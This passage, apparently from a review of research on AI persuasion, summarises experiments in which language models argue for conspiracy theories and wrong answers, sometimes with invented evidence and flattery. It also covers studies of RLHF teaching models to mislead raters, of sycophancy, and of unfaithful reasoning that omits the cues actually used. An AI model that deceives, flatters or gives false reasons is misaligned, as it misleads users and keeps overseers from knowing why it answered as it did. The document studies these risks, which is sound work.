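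In the first two studies, people also thought better of the model when it argued for the theory. In Study 1, they rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 when it argued against, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so a model that defended the theory was agreeing with them. But when Costello and colleagues combined all four studies and kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, ratings were somewhat higher for arguing against the theories. The later studies must have reversed the earlier pattern, so there is no good evidence that people generally prefer the false side.

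### Correcting the belief afterwards

Before leaving, participants who had heard arguments for a theory read that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to another copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in Study 1, to 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in Study 2, to 3.2 points below it.

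Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the persuasion. Belief did end below its starting point, but people who heard only the arguments against their theory ended 12.1 points below theirs. The false case may therefore have left belief about six points higher than it would otherwise have been. Some of that gap could be due to a difference between the conversations, since the correction dealt with particular false claims rather than the theory as a whole.

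Discredited beliefs persisted much more in the firefighter experiments by Anderson and colleagues, where the debriefing didn't address people's own arguments for the theory. The corrective conversation challenged the arguments as well as the claim. Conditions for correction were also close to ideal, because the conversation came within minutes, covered everything the first model had said and included an admission of possible deception. The researchers took the final rating immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether the correction lasts.

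### Misleading people with accurate claims

Study 3 repeated Study 2, except that the model was no longer allowed to invent evidence and was told to use accurate and truthful arguments on both sides. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but it raised belief by only 4.55 when it argued for one. The new instruction created a truth advantage of more than six points.

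Part of the reason is that the model often stopped defending the theory. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations where it should have argued for one, it did not, and in many of these it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued as instructed, but belief rose by only about 7.7 points, 64 per cent of the effect in Study 2. By this rough calculation, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the drop in the effect from 11.9 to 4.55 points, and the model's changes of side account for the remainder. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the changes of side, which seems to understate how much the false evidence had been contributing.

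Belief still rose when few of the model's claims were false. An automated fact-checker with web access classed 5.9 per cent of the claims supporting the theories as false in Study 3, compared with 22.8 per cent in Study 2. Most of the model's claims were accurate even when it had permission to lie. In the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3.

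Costello and colleagues explain this as paltering, since the model could still mislead by selecting and arranging true statements. In a conversation, though, the listener can ask for what is missing. If a model were defending the vaccine headline with true facts and the listener asked what share of world emissions the industry produces, a truthful answer would destroy its case. But a listener who doesn't think to ask may never learn the figure.

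The result for the most accurate conversations is less certain than it looks, because those conversations may have been about more plausible theories. The fact-checker classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, but some fell in between, and the topics included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. This problem doesn't affect the rise of 4.55 points, because participants in Study 3 chose their theories before the researchers randomly assigned a side.

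### Newer models, and one that wouldn't do it

Study 4 tested four newer models with their ordinary safeguards in place and allowed them to invent evidence. The table compares three of them with GPT-4o. "Complied" means the model tried to argue for the theory when told to, and the last column gives the share of its supporting claims that the fact-checker classed as false.

| Model | Belief change, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | Complied | False claims when arguing for |
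|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |

The newer models had larger effects in both directions. They also wrote about twice as much per conversation as the ordinary GPT-4o, and the extra information may explain some of the difference. Claude raised belief the most, although its share of false claims was about half that of the other two models. Three models that differ in many ways can't establish how the share of false claims relates to persuasiveness.

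The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly would not promote the theories. When told to argue for one, it argued against it in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 per cent. Belief fell by 14.0 points on average among the people it was told to persuade, and only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false. The researchers had given it the same permission to lie as the other models, so the difference came from how OpenAI had built it. They tried only one set of instructions, and someone determined to get around its safeguards might have found others that worked.

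Participants in Study 4 also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When the models argued for a theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. This difference between arguing for and against a theory also appeared among people whose private belief had not moved in the direction the model argued for. People may be wary of damaging their reputation by posting something that turns out to be false.

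These are statements of intention, since nobody published anything. If they are accurate, a false argument may change people's beliefs without spreading much further through their posts. It could still affect private decisions, such as whether to accept a vaccine.

### An adviser that is always wrong

In everyday use, people return to the same chatbot many times, and a poor record might discourage them from trusting it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants did about as well as they would have by guessing. They then discussed five of the questions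 with an adviser, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and to lie if necessary. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

For each participant, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5 and the participants were American students.

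In the first experiment, the 123 participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about, they switched answers 95 per cent of the time if the adviser had been right on all four earlier questions, 80 per cent if it had been right on two of them, and 61 per cent if it had been wrong on all four. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would have switched about 40 per cent of the time by chance, so four demonstrated errors made the adviser less persuasive but did not make people ignore it.

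The second experiment, with 128 participants, left out the correct answers. The switching rates were 90, 88 and 89 per cent, so the adviser's record made almost no difference.

A third experiment, with 420 people, made persuasion harder and assigned feedback at random. The fifth question was now the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 per cent, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. The table shows how often people gave up their correct answer.

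| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser that had been wrong four times was at least as persuasive as the one that had been right. Chance could explain its ten-point lead, but people showed no sign of having learned to distrust it. With feedback, people did learn, from hints as well as from conversations. This suggests they were mainly noticing how well the adviser's answers predicted the truth, rather than building a relationship with it.

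People partly noticed the false arguments. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded people who disagreed with it and received no feedback 81 per cent of the time when its answer was true and 48 per cent when it was false. In the second experiment, participants said afterwards that the adviser with the worse record had been wrong more often. Yet this did not make them less likely to follow it on the last question. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

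Even people who had feedback could not tell why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those whose adviser was always wrong thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been told to mislead them (5.9).

The students earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they may have tried less hard than someone making a real decision. Feedback in the experiments was also much clearer than it usually is outside them. A person who takes a chatbot's advice about diet or a career may wait years to see the outcome, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

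### What conversation added

In the third experiment, conversations changed people's minds 42 per cent of the time and hints 17 per cent. The gap is much larger than the one Danry and colleagues found between verdicts with and without GPT-3's reasons. But the hint gave no reasons, so this comparison combines the effect of hearing reasons with the effect of being able to discuss them. A third group who read a written explanation would have separated these effects. The nearest evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, in which conversations moved political opinions more than single messages did.

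Jones and colleagues found that the number of messages had little or no relationship with success. Conversation might still persuade by answering objections, which would give longer exchanges an advantage. People who are hard to convince probably keep talking for longer, and that would hide any benefit of the extra replies.

They also had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most clearly linked to successful persuasion. When the AI adviser flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had begun the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the difference. Technically true but misleading statements were also linked to successful persuasion, although two human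 coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

People who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly gave more correct answers at the start but were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant, although Danry and colleagues had found no such effect for scores on a short test of cognitive reflection. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to sway in either direction, and frequent users of AI were harder to sway.

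### Human persuaders

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, other participants recruited online. All the people being advised received feedback. Overall, they ended up with the adviser's assigned answer 83 per cent of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65 per cent when it was a human. GPT-5 was persuasive even though 94 per cent of the people who talked to it realised that it was an AI system.

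A good record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 succeeded 90 per cent of the time if it had been right throughout and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent. One likely reason is that people often explained right answers badly. Human advisers made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations where they defended a true answer, compared with 4.8 per cent for GPT-5. One human adviser claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Feedback then showed that the adviser had been right, but the explanation had given the listener little reason to think the adviser knew why.

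These human advisers had no particular skill. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid theirs to persuade, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader was assigned to defend, which was true for about half of the questions and false for the rest.

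Claude got people to choose the false answer 45.7 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent for the paid humans. Its lead was smaller for true answers (88.6 against 85.1 per cent), but the humans' high score left less room for improvement. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 also did better than the humans at defending false answers but not detectably better at defending true ones. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment.

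The quiz takers seem to have become more wary of Claude over the quiz. Compliance with its false arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with its true ones stayed roughly level. After people had held firmly to a right answer against Claude, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. The same gap did not appear with human persuaders, as it should have if some people were simply harder to persuade. This growing wariness conflicts with what Jones and colleagues found when they gave no feedback. Payment for right answers may have made the quiz takers more alert to signs that their adviser was unreliable.

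In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, unrestricted AI was more persuasive than even champion debaters. The conversations were about policy but included factual claims, and listeners were poor at noticing which ones were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These are correlations, since false claims were not assigned at random, but they fit the conspiracy experiments, where people who heard many falsehoods still thought the arguments were strong.

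When the same team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The other experiments here had no equivalent follow-up, and the false beliefs they studied may fade faster or more slowly than opinions about policy.

### Does truth have an advantage?

In Liu and colleagues' study, Claude succeeded with 89 per cent of true answers and 46 per cent of false ones. People who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70.2 per cent of the time, so they would have got many of the questions right without Claude, and the gap between its success rates overstates its advantage when arguing for the truth. Compared with working alone, people's accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points when Claude defended the true answer and fell by 15.1 when it defended the false one. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

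These figures suggest no truth advantage, but they have the opposite problem. People working alone got only about 30 per cent of the answers wrong, so true arguments had much less room to raise accuracy than false arguments had to lower it. Claude's true arguments corrected 41 per cent of the mistakes people would have made, while its false arguments overturned 22 per cent of the answers they would have got right, a clear advantage for truth by this measure. The reported numbers are also slightly inconsistent, because accuracy after true arguments was 82.4 per cent but should match the 88.6 per cent who chose the true answer. If the higher figure is right, the gain from true arguments was larger than the loss from false ones.

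Jones and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by analysing only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant. Their planned tests gave mixed results. In the first experiment, where participants were unsure, GPT-4.5 succeeded slightly more often with false answers (82 per cent) than with true ones (76 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the fourth, where participants were confident, human advisers succeeded 65 per cent of the time with true answers and 33 per cent with false ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 78 and 63 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.060). The experiment was too small to show whether the advantage of true answers was smaller for GPT-5 than for human advisers.

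In 677 such conversations with AI advisers, pooled from all four experiments, the truth advantage was larger among people who had been more confident beforehand. It was about one percentage point among those who were 50 per cent confident in their own answer and about 17 points among those who were 90 per cent confident.

Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they had been right. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the estimated chance of talking them out of the right answer fell from 82 to 60 per cent. People who had been wrong were almost as easy to correct when they were confident (77 per cent) as when they were not (83 per cent). People who are confident of a right answer may often understand the reason for it and can use that reason to counter a false argument, whereas confidence in a wrong answer to a puzzle may rest on an intuition that a good explanation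 can overturn.

Bare hints showed no such pattern. In the third experiment, when people without feedback disagreed with a hint, they followed it 25 per cent of the time if it was true and 32 per cent if it was false. Someone who knows why their answer is right can find the flaw in an argument, but a one-line contradiction gives them little to check.

Some false positions are also hard to defend without self-contradiction. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9. Models assigned to argue for day 5 conceded in 54 per cent of conversations. Across all the questions, AI advisers conceded in 8 per cent of the conversations where they defended a falsehood, and in one of the 1,467 where they defended the truth. Concessions were rare in the combined analysis, and excluding them strengthened the link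 between confidence and the truth advantage. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the questions that caused the most trouble.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an older study, found the largest truth advantage. Its judges questioned a single consultant who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Dishonest AI consultants deceived judges only 13 per cent of the time, while honest ones convinced them 74 per cent of the time. Dishonest human consultants deceived them 40 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that judges caught the AI in clumsy lies or got it to give good arguments for the other side. Newer models make fewer such slips. Jones and colleagues note that in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the truth advantage of a single adviser shrank as the adviser became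 more persuasive. Human judges in that study were more accurate when they heard two opposed debaters, one of whom had a reason to point out the other's errors. People discussing conspiracy theories with a single model had no opposing debater to point out its errors.

Most of these results are compatible, given the differences between the experiments. Costello and colleagues deliberately recruited undecided people, the group in which Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage. The tasks also differed, because listeners can work through a logic puzzle themselves but can't check invented evidence about a secret government programme during the conversation.

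The instructions also mattered because the truth advantage in Study 3, and the much larger one with GPT-5.2, came from what the models would say, not from listeners' ability to recognise a falsehood. The advantage protects people only while they are talking to a model that behaves this way.

Listeners also provide only limited protection, because they are seldom both confident and right about questions like these. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people gave only 21 per cent of their first answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong, so only about one first answer in nine was both confident and right. The researchers chose difficult questions, but people also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

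## How AI systems come to give convincing false explanations

In most of the conversation experiments, researchers told the model which side to argue. In everyday use, models usually give false explanations without such an instruction. A model can get an answer wrong and then give reasons for it, or its training may have rewarded convincing arguments whether or not they were correct. Some people also deliberately ask for arguments for a falsehood. These causes can overlap.

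### Reasons for a wrong answer

A language model writes text by repeatedly calculating which words, or parts of words, are likely to come next and adding one of them. If its answer begins with "Yes", reasons for "yes" are likely to follow, because that is how people write. The same calculation produces the reasons whether "yes" is right or wrong, so reasons for a wrong answer can be as fluent as reasons for a right one. Danry and colleagues relied on this when they wrote the opening words of GPT-3's explanations themselves. Newer systems often write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help them correct a mistake, but an early mistake can also carry through to the answer.

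Some questions ask for a false explanation directly. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One asked popular chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. A chatbot that accepts this premise will give a false explanation even if it never states that the claim is true. All the chatbots rejected the premise, and on average they debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse.

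*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is one of the largest audits of AI answers to ordinary news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of responses and a significant sourcing problem in 31 per cent. The figure closest to an error rate is the 20 per cent that contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information (*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*).

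These percentages count flawed responses. A response could count as inaccurate because of a serious invented detail even if its conclusion was right, so the audit doesn't show how often wrong answers came with false reasons. The assistants seem to be improving. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, notes that the share of answers about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in an earlier BBC study to 37 per cent in this one.

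A health audit has the same limitation. *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) tested five chatbots with ten questions on each of five subjects, including cancer and vaccines. Experts judged 30 per cent of the responses somewhat problematic and 19.6 per cent highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026). The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. The tests also date from February 2025, and newer models may do better.

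One study checked chatbots' answers and the sources cited for them separately, although the account of it is second-hand. Zakon.kz's *ИИ-чатботы ошибаются и выдумывают источники*, a Russian-language article relaying Fox News, describes how researchers put 100 questions about American political controversies to four chatbots. The chatbots correctly handled between 73 and 94 per cent of the claims, depending on the chatbot and on whether the misconception was left-wing or right-wing. But of the 419 links they cited, only 46 per cent worked and supported what the chatbot said, and 104 led to pages that did not exist. If these figures are right, many correct answers must have come with bad sources, so counting only wrong answers badly understates how often the stated support is unsound.

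Publishing a correction does not always stop AI models from repeating misinformation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity had written about them.

### Training on human approval

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare or score the model's answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. This training can reward errors that the raters miss.

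Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Raters approve 90 per cent of right answers, 30 per cent of wrong answers with clumsy arguments and 70 per cent of wrong answers with smooth ones. If the model's arguments start out clumsy, it could win more approval either by answering more questions correctly or by arguing more smoothly for its wrong answers.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approved |
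|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 66 |
| Smoother arguments for wrong answers | 54 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 82 |
| Ten more right answers | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72 |

Smoother arguments raise approval by 16 points without making the model more accurate. To gain as much from accuracy alone, the model would need about 27 more right answers. The share of approved answers that are wrong also rises, from 18 to 34 per cent, so developers can infer less about accuracy from the raters' approval. If the raters caught every error, smoother arguments would not raise approval. The outcome also depends on what the model can learn, since a model that can find the right answers has another way to raise its score.

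Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and the other from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second, another model wrote computer programs and earned a reward for passing two simple tests.

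Real people then judged 250 outputs from before and after training for each task. The 35 people who judged the arguments could see the passage and had three minutes per question and a bonus for correct judgments. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

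| | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the model sometimes defended one option at the start and the other at the end, and readers noticed. Si and colleagues found that readers caught ChatGPT's errors in much the same way. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more relevant. In one case, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

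### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw just the first 500 or so tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. After using GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, they estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from them. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing arguments.

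They then repeated the training for one of the three settings, using a newer model and a reward model that could both read whole passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it fell from about 52 to 50 per cent. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened passages can't fully explain the original pattern.

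In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original team says that many companies also shorten their training texts, and that the team hid the passages from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long article. The second point is reasonable, since a rater who can't check an answer must judge it mostly by how convincing it sounds. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning that the texts were shortened or the passages hidden.

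Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. Their model still got 28 per cent of the questions wrong after training, and people might have found those wrong answers more convincing than before. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that training can make errors more persuasive when neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts, but it is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect in commercial chatbots.

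A later experiment removed part of the problem by giving the model the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbots could see the full list of product features, but the shoppers could not and had to ask about them. One version learned from ratings made right after the conversation, and another from ratings made after the shopper had found out whether the purchase met their needs. Training on the immediate ratings could teach a chatbot to lie. In one example, the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

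Two hundred people then tried the chatbots. Right after the conversation, they were about equally satisfied with the version trained on immediate ratings (3.74 out of 5) and the one trained on delayed ratings (3.69). Once they learned how their choices had turned out, satisfaction with the first fell to 2.65, while satisfaction with the second barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item, was 64 per cent for the first and 23 per cent for the second.

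The results support the idea that raters can reward falsehoods they cannot check. But a language model stood in for the raters and shoppers during training, so real raters might have taught the chatbots something different. The human study also had no untrained chatbot for comparison, so the evidence that training on immediate ratings made the advice worse comes from simulations, in which satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell.

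### Agreeing with the user

Training a model on human approval can also teach it to agree with people. When a user already believes a falsehood, the model may then add reasons to believe it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that human evaluators tend to prefer responses that match a user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable.

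Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training will make this tendency stronger. Suppose that, before training, a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability *p*. If the training is weak, the change in that probability is approximately

training strength × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

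Agreement becomes more common only if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. The middle term is largest when the model is equally likely to agree or correct. It is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.02 for one that agrees 2 per cent of the time, so the same difference in reward has about 13 times as much effect on the first. So a model is easiest to push into agreement where it is unsure of the facts. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can matter more than the averages.

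Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a mistaken user. They took factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user became more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

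These reward models favoured the truth more often than not, which is more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. The replies were also artificial, because the researchers had told the model whether to agree. But rewarding agreement on a third of questions would still affect many conversations, and the people in them would hear reasons for something they already believed. Colombo and colleagues' results suggest that people find such reasons especially good.

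### Arguments for a falsehood on request

Several chatbots will produce false material when asked. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* describes tests in which the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four of them for false reports on subjects such as election fraud, vaccines and climate change. ChatGPT produced most of what the journalists requested, sometimes after small changes of wording, while Meta AI produced only one fake post. In one case ChatGPT refused to write the text but made the accompanying image. The tests did not measure whether anyone believed the results.

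People running real influence campaigns use these systems too. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes four covert influence operations among its cases. In one operation, six tweets from six different accounts matched comments ChatGPT had generated, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). In another case, ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations.

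Later cases are similar. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. These accounts also used ChatGPT to write and polish reports on their own work. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community.

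These details show what the campaigns produced, but not whether it persuaded anyone. A tweet that matches generated text shows only that somebody posted the text. An operator's own work report wouldn't settle the matter either, because the operator has a reason to make the campaign look successful. Much of the material also consists of short comments, images and invented identities rather than reasoned arguments. And OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, while its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that operators may use different companies' models at different stages.

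The best evidence that AI models can persuade people of falsehoods on request therefore still comes from experiments such as those by Costello and colleagues. Most models in those experiments raised belief in conspiracy theories when told to, although GPT-5.2 mostly refused. The participants had agreed to a conversation of several messages. Someone scrolling past a comment gives it far less attention, so real campaigns could have much smaller effects.

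A deliberate campaign can also reach people through an assistant that nobody has instructed to mislead them. NPR reports that researchers are concerned governments may plant false stories online for AI systems to find and repeat. An assistant that repeated one of these stories would be giving a false explanation by mistake.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

An explanation may also differ from the actual reason the system gave its answer. The system produces an answer through a calculation involving billions of numbers. When someone asks for its reasons, it runs a new calculation to write a reply, and nothing guarantees that the reply describes the first one. Training the system to give explanations that people approve of doesn't solve this, because raters can't see the calculation and can only judge whether an explanation looks right.

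*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises an early demonstration by Turpin and colleagues (2023) that models can use written reasoning to justify answers taken from superficial cues in the prompt. In one test, the right answer to every example question was A. The models then tended to choose A on a new question too, and gave reasons about the subject without mentioning the pattern.

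Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added a hint to each question and looked at cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. If the hint was the user's own opinion, a model that didn't mention it would seem to confirm that opinion independently when it was only repeating it.

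Reasoning models may still give more faithful explanations than ordinary models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful, although that study used only hints about what the user believed. A model can also mention hints more often than its predecessors and still omit most of them.

Models can give unfaithful explanations without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one sign of this: a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. At least one of those explanations must be false, and the model may have been biased towards "yes" before it compared the rivers. The study found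 that reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Researchers have also tested whether a model's answer changes when they cut its written reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend much on the written steps. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports that models can still reach the right answer after such changes, but repeats a caution that these tests measure how consistent a model's outputs are, not how it works inside. A model might also correct the inserted mistake without writing the correction down, in which case the original reasoning could have been faithful.

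*Lie to Me* cites research suggesting that a model's internal line of thought may be more faithful than its final answer. Many chatbots hide that line of thought or show only a summary, so people may be reading the less faithful explanation.

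## What helps people judge explanations

Telling a model to keep to the truth reduces the number of false explanations, but readers will still see some and have to judge them. Researchers have tried to help by adding links or evidence, delaying the explanation, turning it into a question, showing an opposing argument, and teaching people to reason better.

A remedy can lower overreliance just by making people suspicious. To improve discernment, it has to widen the gap between the rates at which they accept right and wrong answers. Suppose users accept 80 per cent of an assistant's right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, and a warning lowers both figures by 20 points. They now accept fewer wrong answers but are no better at telling them from right ones, because the gap is still 20 points. If the assistant is right nine times out of ten, the warning leads users to reject 18 more right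 answers and two more wrong ones in every hundred answers.

### Links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and links separately in a preregistered experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from a fictional AI system called Theta. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both the right and the wrong answers, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants never learned which.

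| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gap (percentage points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. Even without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often (78.2 per cent) than with right ones (67.2 per cent).

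Links alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by about 6, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations raised agreement with both. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues did not find a significant difference between the two increases.

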